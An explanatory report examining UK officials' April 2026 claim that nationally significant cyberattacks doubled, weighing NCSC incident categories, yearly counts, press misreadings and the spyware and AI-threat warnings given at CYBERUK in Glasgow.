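# The UK's April 2026 warning that serious cyberattacks had doubled

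## What did UK officials say at CYBERUK in April 2026?

In April 2026 British officials issued three warnings about cyberattacks, timed to a government conference in Glasgow. A minister said in a speech that serious attacks on the country had doubled in a year, though the head of the agency that counts them told the conference that their number was "fairly steady". Officials told a reporter in a briefing that about 100 countries had bought commercial tools for breaking into phones and networks. Several officials also said that artificial intelligence was making it much quicker to find and use the weak points in software. News sites across Europe combined the three claims into a single story of a fast-rising threat.

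### The NCSC, GCHQ and CYBERUK

That agency is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helps defend the country's computer systems. It publishes security guidance, alerts organisations to signs of malicious activity on their networks, and helps respond to serious attacks. Richard Horne (2024) described its mission as making the UK "the safest place to live and work online" in *NCSC CEO’s speech to mark the launch of the NCSC Annual Review*. He was then new as chief executive, and he still held the job in April 2026.

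The NCSC is part of GCHQ, the British agency that gathers intelligence from communications and other electronic signals. GCHQ grew out of the wartime codebreaking at Bletchley Park, which its director, Anne Keast-Butler (2026), called "hallowed ground" for the organisation in *2026 GCHQ Annual Lecture*. The NCSC's place in GCHQ matters when weighing the April claims because it can know things about foreign governments that an ordinary civilian regulator could not, and it can publish a conclusion, such as a number of countries, while keeping the underlying intelligence secret.

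The NCSC runs CYBERUK every year and bills it as the government's "flagship cyber security event" (NCSC, 2026). Officials, companies and academics attend, and ministers use it to announce policy. The 2026 conference ran from 21 to 23 April at the SEC in Glasgow, according to ADS Advance's *UK urged to take AI cyber threats seriously* (2026). It fell in the NCSC's tenth anniversary year, and its theme was "The next decade: accelerating our cyber defence".

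### Some terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use, and an exploit is the code or technique that uses it. When the maker learns of a vulnerability, it normally issues a patch, an update that removes the flaw. A patch protects only the people who install it, so a vulnerability that has been widely known for years can still let attackers into machines that nobody has updated. A zero-day is a vulnerability for which the maker has no fix yet, usually because it does not know of the flaw, so even an organisation that installs every patch on the day it appears is still exposed to zero-days.

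Ransomware is malicious software that locks or steals data so that criminals can demand payment. Commercial hacking tools are products and services that private firms sell, mostly to governments, for breaking into devices or networks. The best-known kind is spyware, which secretly takes data from a phone or computer. The usual examples are NSO's Pegasus and Intellexa's Predator.

The NCSC sorts the incidents it handles into six categories of severity and calls those in the top three "nationally significant". Officials were referring to the number of these incidents when they said in April that serious attacks had doubled. That number excludes most cyberattacks on British organisations.

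### The months before the conference

People hearing the warnings had already seen what an attack could do to a large company. In spring 2025, attackers hit Marks & Spencer, the Co-op and Harrods within weeks of one another. The retailers' troubles were still in the news during that year's CYBERUK in Manchester, where a minister likened the attacks to an old-fashioned protection racket in a speech titled *Cyber is a poster child for growth*. Attackers hit the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover later in 2025, and that attack was still the standard example the following year. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*, a trade association's summary of the agency's yearly report, cites it for the "severe and prolonged disruption" that one attack can bring to individuals and the wider economy.

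In March 2026, after American and Israeli strikes in the war with Iran had killed the country's Supreme Leader, the NCSC told British organisations that they faced a heightened risk of indirect cyber threats, particularly if they had a presence or suppliers in the Middle East. The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) gives this as part of the background to the Glasgow speeches, along with an NCSC advisory from earlier in April, which warned that Russian military intelligence was taking over home and small-office routers to intercept passwords.

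In April the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model so good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities that the company kept it from general release. The British government responded before the conference opened. The National Protective Security Authority, part of the domestic intelligence service MI5, warned companies that run essential services, from nuclear energy to telecommunications, of the emerging risk, according to Mediafax's *Serviciile britanice*. The Security Minister, Dan Jarvis (2026), said in *Security Minister’s speech to CYBERUK 2026* that he and the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, had published an open letter the week before urging businesses to strengthen their defences.

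### The preview in Politico

Most readers first read the three claims in Mason Boycott-Owen's preview of the conference for Politico, published shortly before the speeches. Outlets in Italy, Romania and Ukraine quickly retold it. Of these retellings, Cybersecurity Italia's *Spyware, allarme Uk* identifies the source most clearly, reporting that the NCSC had given Politico its assessment before the conference.

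In that briefing, the NCSC told Politico that about 100 countries, more than half of the world's total, had acquired commercial technology that could break into critical infrastructure, companies and private networks in the UK. SC Media's *UK intelligence warns of widespread commercial spyware access by governments* gave the previous year's estimate as 80. The agency also said that governments had long used spyware against journalists and dissidents, but that bankers and wealthy executives were now increasingly among the targets. Jarvis did not mention the figure of 100 countries in his speech, and press accounts of Horne's speech do not attribute it to him.

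The 100-country figure is also a count of states that have bought spyware. Cybersecurity Italia described them in its headline as "able to hit us", which is a fair reading of what the tools can do, but a state that buys spyware to watch its own opposition has not attacked Britain by doing so.

Press reports differed on what had doubled. Cybersecurity Italia wrote that attacks "of national significance" had doubled in a single year. The Ukrainian site iPress dropped that qualifier and reported in *Британія попереджає про нову еру кібератак на тлі розвитку штучного інтелекту* ("Britain warns of a new era of cyberattacks amid the development of artificial intelligence") that cyberattacks on state and private systems in general had roughly doubled. No official said that. The headline's phrase "new era" best sums up how the press took the AI warning, but it does not appear in Jarvis's text or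 in the passages of Horne's speech that reporters quoted.

Politico's preview already included what Horne said about AI and Jarvis's lines about a "generational endeavour", so Politico evidently had advance extracts of both speeches. Bloomberg had also seen Horne's remarks before he gave them. Its story, which Insurance Journal ran as *UK Says Iran, China Drive Regular Significant Cyberattacks* (2026), led with foreign governments and a rate of four consequential attacks a week, whereas Politico reported that serious attacks had doubled.

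### Horne's speech

Horne and Jarvis gave the opening keynotes on Wednesday 22 April. Horne told the conference that the country was in a "perfect storm" of "rapid technological change and rising geopolitical tensions" (Mark Rowe, *NCSC chief on ‘perfect storm’*). On technology, he pointed to AI and to quantum computers, which may one day break the encryption that most systems rely on. On geopolitics, he spoke of the "most seismic geopolitical shift in modern history". He borrowed the phrase "space between peace and war" from Blaise Metreweli, the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6 (techUK, *Government reinforces its message that there’s no excuse for failing to address*, 2026).

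Horne spoke only briefly about numbers. He said the NCSC was still handling an average of about four nationally significant incidents a week, according to *UK must brace itself for rise in state-backed cyberattacks, security chief says*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times based on a copy of the speech. FutureScot's *Britain's top cyber chief to warn majority of online attacks now orchestrated* describes the number as "fairly steady". The Record adds that the rate had held since Horne first disclosed it in October 2025.

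Horne stressed that most of the nationally significant incidents "now originate directly or indirectly from nation states", and he named China, Russia and Iran. In its opening sentence, FutureScot wrongly attributes most online attacks of all kinds to nation states, but Horne said that criminal activity such as ransomware remained the most common threat to organisations. He also said that if Britain were in or near a conflict, it would probably face attacks "at scale" from hacktivists, people who attack computer systems for a political cause. These could be as disruptive as a major ransomware attack, but victims would not be able to pay a ransom to get their systems back.

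Horne was more careful about AI than some of the reports about him. In a passage that ADS Advance printed at length, he predicted that adversaries "will increasingly apply AI tooling". Referring to media reports from recent days, he then said that frontier AI (the most capable general models of the moment) was "rapidly enabling discovery and exploitation of existing vulnerabilities at scale". The Record paraphrased this as a warning that frontier AI was already enabling adversaries to do so, but Horne's sentence did not mention adversaries. He said the technology would expose code that producers had shipped with significant vulnerabilities, organisations that patched too slowly or incompletely, and old systems that had not been replaced. These problems all predate the AI models. In the same passage, he said AI could prove "a net positive for cyber defence".

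### Jarvis's speech

Jarvis, a former soldier, gave the more alarming of the two speeches. He said attacks on British systems were "increasing in volume, in sophistication, and in ambition". He asked the audience to picture the Jaguar Land Rover attack as a physical crime, with hundreds of masked men smashing up dealerships and driving cars off the forecourt. He said the NCSC had handled "over 200 nationally significant incidents last year", which was "more than double the year before". He took this to mean that the front line had already arrived.

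This is the official statement of the doubling, and it is consistent with what Horne said. Jarvis used "last year" to mean the NCSC's reporting year, which runs from September to August. The agency counted 204 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before. TechRadar's *UK hit by record-breaking four 'nationally significant' cyberattacks each week* covered these figures when they were new. The 204 incidents average 3.9 a week, which matches Horne's "about four". Jarvis was comparing two reporting years, the later of which had ended almost eight months before he spoke, while Horne was describing the rate since then.

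Horne had already announced the rise at the Manchester conference in May 2025, when he said the NCSC had managed twice as many nationally significant incidents since the previous September as in the same months a year earlier, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *"Nationally Significant" Cyber-Attacks Have Doubled, UK’s NCSC Reports*. In Glasgow, Jarvis mentioned the doubling a minute or two after his line about increasing volume, so someone who heard only his speech could easily have thought that attacks were doubling at that moment.

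Jarvis said AI was already lowering the barrier to entry for adversaries, automating attacks, and finding vulnerabilities in critical systems faster than any human team could patch them. As evidence, he cited Mythos, which had "autonomously found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities across major operating systems" in its developer's tests, including some that experts and automated tools had missed for over two decades. The government's AI Security Institute also tested Mythos and rated it better at attacking computer systems than any earlier model. However, The Record pointed out that the institute's simplified test environments had no security team on watch and carried no risk of detection.

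The two men also drew different lessons. Horne focused largely on neglected maintenance, which organisations can fix with the means they already have. Jarvis agreed that basic precautions were the minimum, but argued that the most critical networks would also need national-scale, AI-powered defences that could find and fix vulnerabilities without waiting for a person. He asked the leading AI companies to build these with the government. He also announced a voluntary pledge for large businesses and £90 million for cyber resilience, which Reuters reported would be spread over three years.

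### What the claims leave open

The NCSC decides which attacks count as "nationally significant", so the doubling depends on where it sets the threshold and which attacks it learns about, as well as on how many attacks there were. The comparison also stops in August 2025, so it cannot show whether the rise continued. Horne's phrase "directly or indirectly" could cover both hackers employed by a government and criminals whom a government merely tolerates, and it matters how many of the incidents involve each.

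It is unclear what the 100 countries bought, which could range from a product that reads one suspect's phone to one that can get into a power company's network. States rarely advertise such purchases, so the figure's reliability depends on how the NCSC counted them. On AI, the officials moved between what a model had done in tests, what attackers were already doing and what attackers would soon do. By April 2026 they had published much more about the tests than about the attackers. Neither speech established whether AI had yet changed the attacks Britain was suffering, and the case for spending public money on AI-powered defences depends partly on the answer.

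## Which attacks does the UK count as nationally significant?

In the year to August 2025, the NCSC's incident management team received 1,727 reports of possible attacks. From these, it identified 429 incidents that needed its support, including the 204 behind Jarvis's claim, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK: NCSC Reports 130% Spike in "Nationally Significant" Cyber Incidents* (2025). Eighteen of the 204 were "highly significant", the second-highest category, and none were in the highest.

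### From a report to an incident

Reports come from victims and from the NCSC's partners. The team doesn't try to help everyone, and decides where to send its staff based on how severe each attack is and what it could do to the country. In a leaflet for victims, the NCSC says it puts incidents "on networks of national significance" first. The team passes over most of the small incidents, which helps explain why nearly half of those it handles count as nationally significant. Horne put the share at "over half" when he presented the figures in October 2025, but 204 out of 429 is 48%.

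The NCSC sifts out most of the ransomware reports it receives. According to its *Annual Review 2024*, it received 317 reports of ransomware activity in the year to August 2024. These led to 20 incidents that it handled, of which 13 were nationally significant. The same review calls ransomware one of the most pervasive threats that organisations face, so the last figure is a poor guide to how common it is in Britain.

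The NCSC has apparently confused reports with incidents. Its 2024 review mentions 347 reports of stolen data or extortion. The press release for that review, *Risk facing UK "widely underestimated", cyber chief to warn* (2024), describes the 347 as part of the 430 incidents handled, which would mean that four in five incidents involved stolen data. The review is more likely to be right, because it gives the number alongside the ransomware reports.

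The number of reports is a poor guide to the number of attacks. Reports rose from 1,226 in the year to August 2022 to 2,005 in the year to August 2023, and the NCSC attributed the increase to a change in how it collected the data.

### The six categories

The NCSC and the police have used the present scale since 2018. Only the NCSC's incident team and its law enforcement counterparts, including the National Crime Agency (NCA), may assign a category. Because victims have no say in this, the Scottish Government's *Public sector cyber incident co-ordination procedure* leaves out the full definitions. The table below summarises the definitions in the NCSC's *Categorising UK cyber incidents* (2023). COBR is the government's crisis committee, and the regional units are police teams that deal with organised crime.

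| Category | What qualifies | Who leads the response |
|---|---|---|
| 1. National cyber emergency | Sustained disruption of essential services, or harm to national security, with severe economic or social consequences or loss of life | Ministers and the Cabinet Office through COBR; the NCSC coordinates the technical work |
| 2. Highly significant | Serious impact on central government, essential services, a large share of the population or the economy | NCSC, going to COBR if necessary |
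| 3. Significant | Serious impact on a large organisation or on wider or local government, or considerable risk to central government or essential services | NCSC, with law enforcement |
| 4. Substantial | Serious impact on a medium-sized organisation, or considerable risk to a large one or to wider or local government | NCSC, the NCA or a regional unit |
| 5. Moderate | Attack on a small organisation, considerable risk to a medium-sized one, or early signs of activity against a large one or the government | Probably a regional unit or local police, with the NCA's help |
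| 6. Localised | Attack on an individual, or early signs of activity against a small or medium-sized organisation | Local police, with the NCA's help |

The UK counts attacks in Categories 1 to 3 as nationally significant. The main difference a victim notices is who gets in touch. The Local Government Association's *Reporting to the NCSC* tells English councils to expect contact with central government, the NCA and the NCSC after an incident in Category 2 or 3. For less serious incidents, the NCSC typically gives the details to the NCA, which passes the case to a regional unit or the local police force.

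Of the 204 nationally significant incidents, 18 were highly significant and the other 186 were in Category 3. The typical nationally significant incident is therefore a serious attack on one large company or one council, or an attack that put something more important at risk. The category depends heavily on the victim's size. Ransomware that closes a large manufacturer belongs in Category 3 and counts towards the national figure, while the same ransomware at a medium-sized competitor belongs in Category 4 and is not counted.

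An attack on critical national infrastructure, the systems behind services such as power, water and health, does not automatically count as nationally significant. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* (2026) reports that Horne said in a lecture that the NCSC had managed more than 200 incidents affecting that infrastructure and the organisations supporting it in the year to May 2026. This count is separate from Jarvis's "over 200". ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026) reports that the NCSC found only 80 nationally significant incidents of any kind in the year to August 2026. The two periods share nine months, so many of the infrastructure incidents must have ranked lower.

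### Has the line moved?

One press report gives some reason to suspect that the NCSC lowered its threshold between the two years Jarvis compared. In May 2025, Infosecurity Magazine reported that nationally significant incidents included those that "affect medium-sized organizations" or pose a considerable risk to large ones or to local government. That is very nearly the definition of Category 4. If the NCSC had begun to include Category 4, the comparison with earlier years would have been worthless.

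The NCSC's own documents suggest that the threshold for national significance has not changed. When the agency launched the scale in 2018, it asked victims to report anything in Categories 1 to 3 directly to it and called the boundary the "national impact threshold", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC: New Categorization Framework Will Improve Cyber-Response*. The Jersey Evening Post's *Cyber security agencies overhaul grading system for online attacks*, written at the same time, already places large organisations and local government in Category 3 and medium-sized firms lower. A chart in the NCSC's 2024 review labels that year's 89 incidents "highly significant and significant", which are the names of Categories 2 and 3.

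Tripwire (2025) defines the top three categories for the year with 204 nationally significant incidents in almost the same words as the 2023 text. Infosecurity Magazine returned to "the top three" when it covered the final figures that October.

Somebody most likely copied the May definition from the wrong row of the table. Trade publications get this scale wrong quite often. Tripwire wrote that the NCSC sorts all incidents into three categories, and Expert Insights' *UK Sees A 50% YoY Increase In Significant Cybersecurity Incidents* (2025) described all nationally significant incidents using the wording for Category 1, the national emergency.

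The NCSC puts no numbers on "serious", "large" or "considerable", so its staff could apply the definition more strictly or more leniently from year to year even if the wording stays the same. Outsiders cannot check whether this has happened, because the agency publishes totals rather than a list of cases. Infosecurity Magazine pointed out that the agency's 2025 review did not identify even the 18 highly significant incidents.

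Figures from before 2018 use a different scale. The NCSC then had three categories, and it said it had dealt with more than 800 "significant" incidents since October 2016, according to Computer Weekly's *New cyber incident classification to boost UK response*. That figure can't be compared with the 89 for 2023–24 to show a fall in serious attacks, because the meaning of "significant" had changed.

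### What the count misses and what it mixes together

The NCSC can count only the attacks it is told about or finds itself. It is not a regulator, and it has to persuade victims to come forward. In its *Reporting incidents infographic* (2023), the NCSC promises not to share victims' information with regulators without asking first, and says regulators often view companies more favourably if they have worked with it. A company that prefers to pay a ransom quietly can still stay out of the figures, and the number that do so is unknown.

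Spies try to stay hidden, so their attacks can enter the figures late or never. Hackers broke into the Electoral Commission, which oversees British elections, in August 2021, and the commission did not notice until October 2022. The reporting year from September 2021 to August 2022 fell entirely between those dates, so no count published for that year could have included the attack.

Better detection can raise the total. The NCSC sent 542 warnings to organisations under attack in the year to August 2024, up from 258 the year before. Without them, some of those organisations would presumably have found the intruder later or not at all. Almost half the warnings concerned the early stages of a ransomware attack, so they may have reduced the harm, but they also alerted the NCSC to cases it might otherwise have missed.

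The total also includes attacks that threatened serious harm but didn't cause it. An intrusion into a power company's network can qualify for Category 3 even if defenders stop it before it does any damage, because the definition includes "considerable risk" to essential services. Category 2 should be stricter, since its definition mentions only serious impact. But Security on Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week* (2025) described the 18 highly significant incidents as ones that "had the potential" for serious impact on essential services. If that is how the NCSC applies the category, some of the 18 may have done little damage.

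When attackers use the same flaw in a popular product against many organisations, the NCSC counts the attacks as separate incidents. In 2023–24, two zero-day flaws, one in Cisco's network equipment and one in Palo Alto Networks' firewalls, led to six nationally significant incidents, 7% of the year's total. The following year, at least 29 of the incidents handled stemmed from a few flaws in Microsoft, Ivanti and Fortinet products, according to Expert Insights. Counting this way makes sense for the NCSC because every victim needs help, but it means that flaws in one company's software can raise the national figure even if the number of attackers has not changed.

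### Jaguar Land Rover and a scale based on money

Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) disclosed on 2 September 2025 that it had shut down its computer systems to contain an attack. Production at its British plants in Solihull, Halewood and Wolverhampton stopped for about five weeks, until the company began a phased restart on 8 October. Dealers had trouble registering cars in what is normally one of their busiest months, and suppliers who built parts to JLR's schedule had nobody to deliver to.

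The Cyber Monitoring Centre, an independent non-profit body with roots in the insurance industry, estimated that the attack cost the British economy £1.9 billion, with a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, and that more than 5,000 organisations suffered losses. JLR bore over half of the cost, mostly through lost production, and the rest fell on suppliers, dealers and local businesses. The centre published this modelled estimate in October 2025, when JLR had only just restarted, so it had to assume how fast production would recover.

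The centre's own scale runs from Category 1, the mildest, to Category 5, the worst, which is the reverse of the NCSC's. It grades events by financial loss and the number of organisations affected, and generally looks only at those that may have cost more than £100 million. It placed JLR in Category 3. It treated that spring's attacks on Marks & Spencer and the Co-op as a single Category 2 event, with a loss of £270 million to £440 million, because they came close together and seemed to be the work of the same group.

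The NCSC, by contrast, has to decide during an attack who should respond, often before anyone knows the cost. Its scale can give a high rank to the theft of government secrets, which might cost the economy nothing that an insurer could measure. The Cyber Monitoring Centre's scale would show little about such a theft, but it does show differences in size that the NCSC's total hides. That total counts the JLR attack as one incident, the same as an intrusion at a water company that the defenders stopped in time.

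By the NCSC's definitions, the JLR attack belongs at least in Category 3 because it seriously harmed a large organisation, and there is a good case for Category 2 because of the damage to the economy. It may not be among the 204, though, because the reporting year ended on 31 August, two days before JLR's announcement. Keast-Butler did mention the attack in the foreword to the 2025 review, but that came out in mid-October and she was writing about recent events in general. If the NCSC counts incidents by the date it takes them on, the JLR attack, the most expensive cyberattack in British history, probably belongs to the following year, when the total was 80.

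### A survey of all firms

The Home Office and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology also commission the annual Cyber Security Breaches Survey, which does not depend on victims contacting the NCSC. Researchers ask a sample of businesses and charities what attacks they have noticed in the past twelve months and how they prepare for them. techUK's *Government publish the cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* notes that the interviews also covered boards, suppliers and, for the first time, the use of AI.

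In the 2025/26 edition, 43% of businesses and 28% of charities had noticed a breach or attack, according to ITPro's *'Depressingly familiar'*. Large businesses were more likely to report one (69%) than the smallest (42%), perhaps partly because they have staff who look for attacks. The overall level was about the same as in the previous edition, which had shown a fall. The ransomware figure dropped to 1%, from 3% in each of the two preceding years.

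Most of the attacks the survey records are phishing, fraudulent messages that try to trick people into giving away a password or opening a harmful file. Phishing reached 38% of businesses. A company that spotted one such email and deleted it counts as having experienced an attack, just as JLR would. The survey is therefore a good measure of how common attacks are among ordinary firms, including those that would never call the NCSC, but it reveals very little about rare disasters. It also relies on firms noticing attacks, so, like the NCSC, it misses intruders who haven't been detected.

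Serious incidents can double while survey results stay flat. The NCSC's count rose by 115 between the two years that Jarvis compared. Britain has more than a million businesses with employees, so no sample survey could have detected the change, even if each of the 115 extra incidents had hit a different company.

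## Did serious attacks on the UK double?

By the NCSC's count, serious attacks more than doubled, from 89 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2024 to 204 in the year to August 2025. The count fell to 80 the following year, nearly eight months of which had passed when Jarvis told the Glasgow conference about the doubling. It is much less clear that the attacks themselves rose and fell so steeply.

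### Five years of figures

The series below starts with the year to August 2022, the earliest year in a chart in the NCSC's 2024 review. The figures for the year to August 2025 come from Infosecurity Magazine and those for the year to August 2026 from ITPro. A forum post on the IT company Advania's site about the 2025 review gives 1, 4, 12 and 18 highly significant incidents over four years. The 2024 review supports the rise from 4 to 12, describing that year's 12 as a threefold increase.

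| Year to August | Reports | Incidents handled | Nationally significant | Share of incidents handled | Highly significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,226 | 355 | 62 | 17% | 1 |
| 2023 | 2,005 | 371 | 62 | 17% | 4 |
| 2024 | 1,957 | 430 | 89 | 21% | 12 |
| 2025 | 1,727 | 429 | 204 | 48% | 18 |
| 2026 | 1,831 | 337 | 80 | 24% | Not in press accounts |

The last row lacks the number of highly significant incidents, which would help to explain the fall. ITPro and techUK don't give it, and neither does *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), The Record's story on the launch of the 2026 review. The NCSC's *7 things we learned* (2026) confirms the total of 337 incidents.

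Nationally significant incidents held at 62 for two years, rose 44% to 89, rose another 129% to 204, and then fell 61% to 80. The latest total is slightly below the one from before the doubling. It is 29% higher than at the start of the series, or about one extra incident every three weeks.

The number of incidents the NCSC handled hardly changed in the year the count of serious incidents doubled. All of the increase came from the share that the NCSC placed in its top three categories, which rose from 21% to 48% and then fell to 24%. CPO Magazine's *UK NCSC Annual Report* noted at the time that the overall totals were comparable with 2024's and that the main difference was how many incidents ranked as nationally significant.

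### How the claim aged

Officials cited the doubling for almost a year, from Horne's first announcement in May 2025 to Jarvis's speech in April 2026. The full-year figures confirmed it in October 2025.

The May announcement covered the months since September, and the attacks on Marks & Spencer, the Co-op and Harrods came only that spring, so the count must have been running well above the previous year's before they happened. The rise may then have steepened. If the 89 incidents of 2023–24 had arrived at an even pace, about 60 would have come by early May, and twice that is 120. That would leave 84 for the last four months of the 2024–25 reporting year, or about five a week. This estimate is rough because the published totals are yearly, but it fits CPO Magazine's description of a wave of ransomware in the spring and summer.

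The number was still circulating in June 2026, when Infosecurity Magazine's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber-Attacks on UK CNI, NCSC Warns* (2026) reported that Horne had disclosed in April that the NCSC had dealt with 204 nationally significant incidents "at the time of its last annual review". The NCSC had already published the figure in October 2025, and it included attacks from as early as September 2024.

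The fall got much less attention. The NCSC released the new total on 3 November 2026, at an event where Horne warned that Britain might soon face "an unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents. Martin's story used that forecast for its headline and did not mention that the count of serious incidents had dropped. ITPro and techUK both reported the figure of 80, but neither compared it with the previous year's 204. Someone who had followed the story since Manchester could easily have thought the numbers were still rising.

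### Mistakes in the coverage

In the October 2025 figures, nationally significant incidents rose by 129%, which Infosecurity Magazine rounded to 130%, and made up 48% of incidents handled. Highly significant incidents rose by 50% and made up 4% of incidents handled.

Writers misapplied all three of the smaller percentages. Briefly's *NCSC demands action amid 50% surge in major UK cyberattacks* mistook the 48% share for growth and called the 204 incidents "a 48 percent rise", which would have produced only 132. Expert Insights applied the 50% rise to all nationally significant incidents. Glasswall's *UK cyber incidents of ‘national significance’ more than double in a year* took 4% of 204 instead of 429, and so reported 8 highly significant incidents when there were 18.

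Other mistakes came from confusing the categories. *Regulatory Outlook*, a bulletin from the law firm Osborne Clarke, refers to "a further 18 incidents", as if these were additional to the 204, which already include them. CIR Magazine's headline, *UK hit by four 'highly significant' cyber attacks a week*, puts the whole total in the higher category. Four a week would be 208 a year, more than eleven times the true number, although the article has the figures right. CPO Magazine's headline understated the frequency by calling nationally significant incidents "now a weekly occurrence". They had come more than once a week in every year of the series, and by then the rate was four a week.

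### Could the rise have been chance?

Counts of rare events vary from year to year even when the underlying risk stays the same. If incidents happen independently of one another, the typical chance difference between two yearly counts is about the square root of their sum. For 89 and 204, that is about 17. The actual difference was 115, nearly seven times as much, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The fall from 204 to 80 is just as far outside the range expected from chance.

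By the same test, the difference between 89 and 80 is negligible. The figures give no good reason to think that serious attacks were more or less common in 2025–26 than two years earlier.

However, incidents are not completely independent. One flaw can produce a batch of them, which makes the yearly count vary more. If every incident had come in a batch of five, the typical difference due to chance would be about 38, and the rise would still be three times that.

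The known batches are also too small to explain the rise. According to CPO Magazine, the 29 incidents that the NCSC linked to Microsoft, Ivanti and Fortinet products in 2024–25 came from just three flaws. Some of the 29 may have ranked below nationally significant, but even if all of them counted, removing them from the 204 leaves 175. For a fair comparison, the six nationally significant incidents that came from two zero-days the year before should also be removed. That leaves 83, so the count still more than doubles. To explain the whole rise, batches like these would have had to add about 115 incidents, four times as many as the NCSC linked to the three products.

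The rise in highly significant incidents from 12 to 18, however, is weak evidence that anything changed that year. Two counts of that size typically differ by between five and six through chance alone, and these differed by six. The 50% increase still became a headline figure, and Horne told the October audience that exposure to serious impacts was "growing at an alarming pace". Jarnecki (2025) cited the increase in *Joseph Jarnecki responds to the National Cyber Security Centre's annual review*, a comment for the security think tank RUSI, while questioning whether British strategy was "moving the dial fast enough".

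The longer-term figures are more persuasive. In October 2025 Horne called the 18 highly significant incidents "a marked increase for the third consecutive year", according to Professional Security. The first two years of the series had 5 such incidents and the next two had 30, a difference far too big to be chance. The growth from 1 a year to 18 was much more gradual than a sudden doubling, but it is probably the best evidence in the NCSC's figures that the threat to Britain had worsened by 2025.

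### More reports, or better detection?

Reports to the NCSC fell by 12% in the year that nationally significant incidents doubled, and rose by 6% in the year that those incidents fell. If companies had simply become more willing to call the NCSC, reports should have risen along with serious incidents.

After the attacks on the retailers, a few dozen large companies might have started reporting intrusions that they would once have kept quiet, and their reports would be hard to spot in those totals, among 1,700 others. This is unlikely to have caused the doubling, though, because Horne was already announcing it within weeks of those attacks. Any new openness among large companies should also have lasted into the following year.

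The effect of detection is harder to judge. In 2023–24, the NCSC more than doubled the number of warnings it sent to organisations under attack, and nationally significant incidents rose by 44%. It is reasonable to suspect a connection.

The latest year's figures are evidence against detection being the main influence on the total. Enrolment in Early Warning, a free service that alerts organisations to signs of trouble on their networks, grew by 52% in 2025–26, according to techUK. ITPro reported that the service notified 8,500 organisations of suspected compromises. The NCSC was apparently seeing more than ever, but it recorded 124 fewer nationally significant incidents. The warnings may have reduced the total, because an organisation that catches an intruder early may never suffer the serious harm that would put the attack in a high category. If so, we can't assume that the same kind of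 work raised the total the year before.

### Worse attacks, or more generous grading?

Reports fell and the number of incidents handled stayed flat, so either the attacks became more severe or staff graded them differently. Horne's explanation was severity. He said in October 2025 that attackers were improving their ability to "cause real impact", but also that far more attacks fail than succeed.

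A government survey of businesses offers some support for this from outside the NCSC. Computer Weekly's *Almost half of UK businesses hit by cyber attacks* reports that the share of firms that had noticed a breach or attack was 50% in 2023–24 and about 43% in each of the next two editions, so attacks in general were not spreading. But in the 2025–26 edition, the share that lost revenue or share value because of one rose from 2% to 5%, and the share whose reputation suffered rose from 1% to 3%. That edition's twelve months overlap with the year of the 204 incidents. Attacks that were no more frequent but did more damage would fit what Horne described. However, most of the firms surveyed are far too small to feature in the NCSC's top categories, so the survey is weak evidence about the attacks the agency counted.

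Ransomware alone probably cannot explain the rise. CPO Magazine reported that the most severe incidents mostly involved ransomware or the theft of data for ransom, and that very few attackers were behind them. In the previous year, only 13 of the 89 nationally significant incidents were ransomware. Ransomware incidents would have had to rise from 13 to about 128 to account for the whole increase, yet the business survey found no growth in ransomware over that period.

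The NCSC's caseload suggests that the increase may reflect a change in how staff graded incidents. Between 2023–24 and 2024–25, nationally significant incidents rose by 115, while the lesser incidents it handled fell by 116, from 341 to 225. The total therefore fell by only one, as it might if staff had put into Category 3 about a third of the cases they would once have put in Category 4 or below. The written definitions apparently did not change, but a manager could have shifted many cases by telling staff to take "considerable risk" more seriously.

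The same pattern could come from a team working at full capacity. Suppose the incident team can take on about 430 cases a year and always accepts the worst ones first. If serious attacks really doubled, the additional ones would displace an equal number of lesser ones, and the total would stay the same. The two years' totals are compatible with this, but they do not show that 430 was a limit, and their near equality might be a coincidence.

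Highly significant incidents (Category 2) provide weak evidence for choosing between the two explanations. More generous grading at the boundary between Categories 3 and 4 would increase Category 3 but not Category 2, while a general worsening should increase both. Category 3 grew by 142%, from 77 incidents to 186, and Category 2 grew by 50%. If Category 2 had grown as fast as nationally significant incidents as a whole, it would have reached about 27. The shortfall is some evidence for more generous grading, but the numbers are small enough that it could be due to chance. The extra attacks may also have been of a kind that hits single companies hard without threatening the country, and those would belong in Category 3 anyway.

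### Why was the next total only 80?

About a third of the fall from 204 nationally significant incidents came from a smaller caseload. The NCSC handled 337 incidents in 2025–26, the fewest in the series and 21% fewer than the year before. If it had still placed 48% of them in the top three categories, the nationally significant total would have been 160. The rest of the fall came from a smaller share of incidents falling in those categories.

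The NCSC's total of 80 nationally significant incidents for the whole year is very hard to reconcile with what Horne said in Glasgow. He put the rate at about four a week and described it as fairly steady. His speech on 22 April came a little over 33 weeks after the start of September 2025, and four incidents a week over that period makes 133. Even if all 80 had come before the speech, the rate up to then would have been 2.4 a week.

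ITPro, techUK and Martin do not explain the fall or the mismatch. techUK's longer account of the launch event, *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026), mentions neither. The NCSC may have given a reason that these accounts did not report.

The simplest explanation for the mismatch is that Horne was using an old number. Four a week is the average for the year to August 2025, and he had been quoting it since October 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's June article also traced the figures he gave in April to the last annual review. If so, serious incidents could have started to fall in the autumn of 2025 while officials kept quoting the old rate. However, reporters who had the speech wrote that the NCSC was "still" handling four a week, which suggests that someone had checked the rate again.

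Horne's average of four a week also doesn't fit the twelve months up to April, even though they include the busy summer of 2025. With at most 80 incidents since September, the NCSC would have needed about 128 between late April and the end of August 2025 to reach that average. That is nearly seven a week, well above the rough estimate of five from the May announcement.

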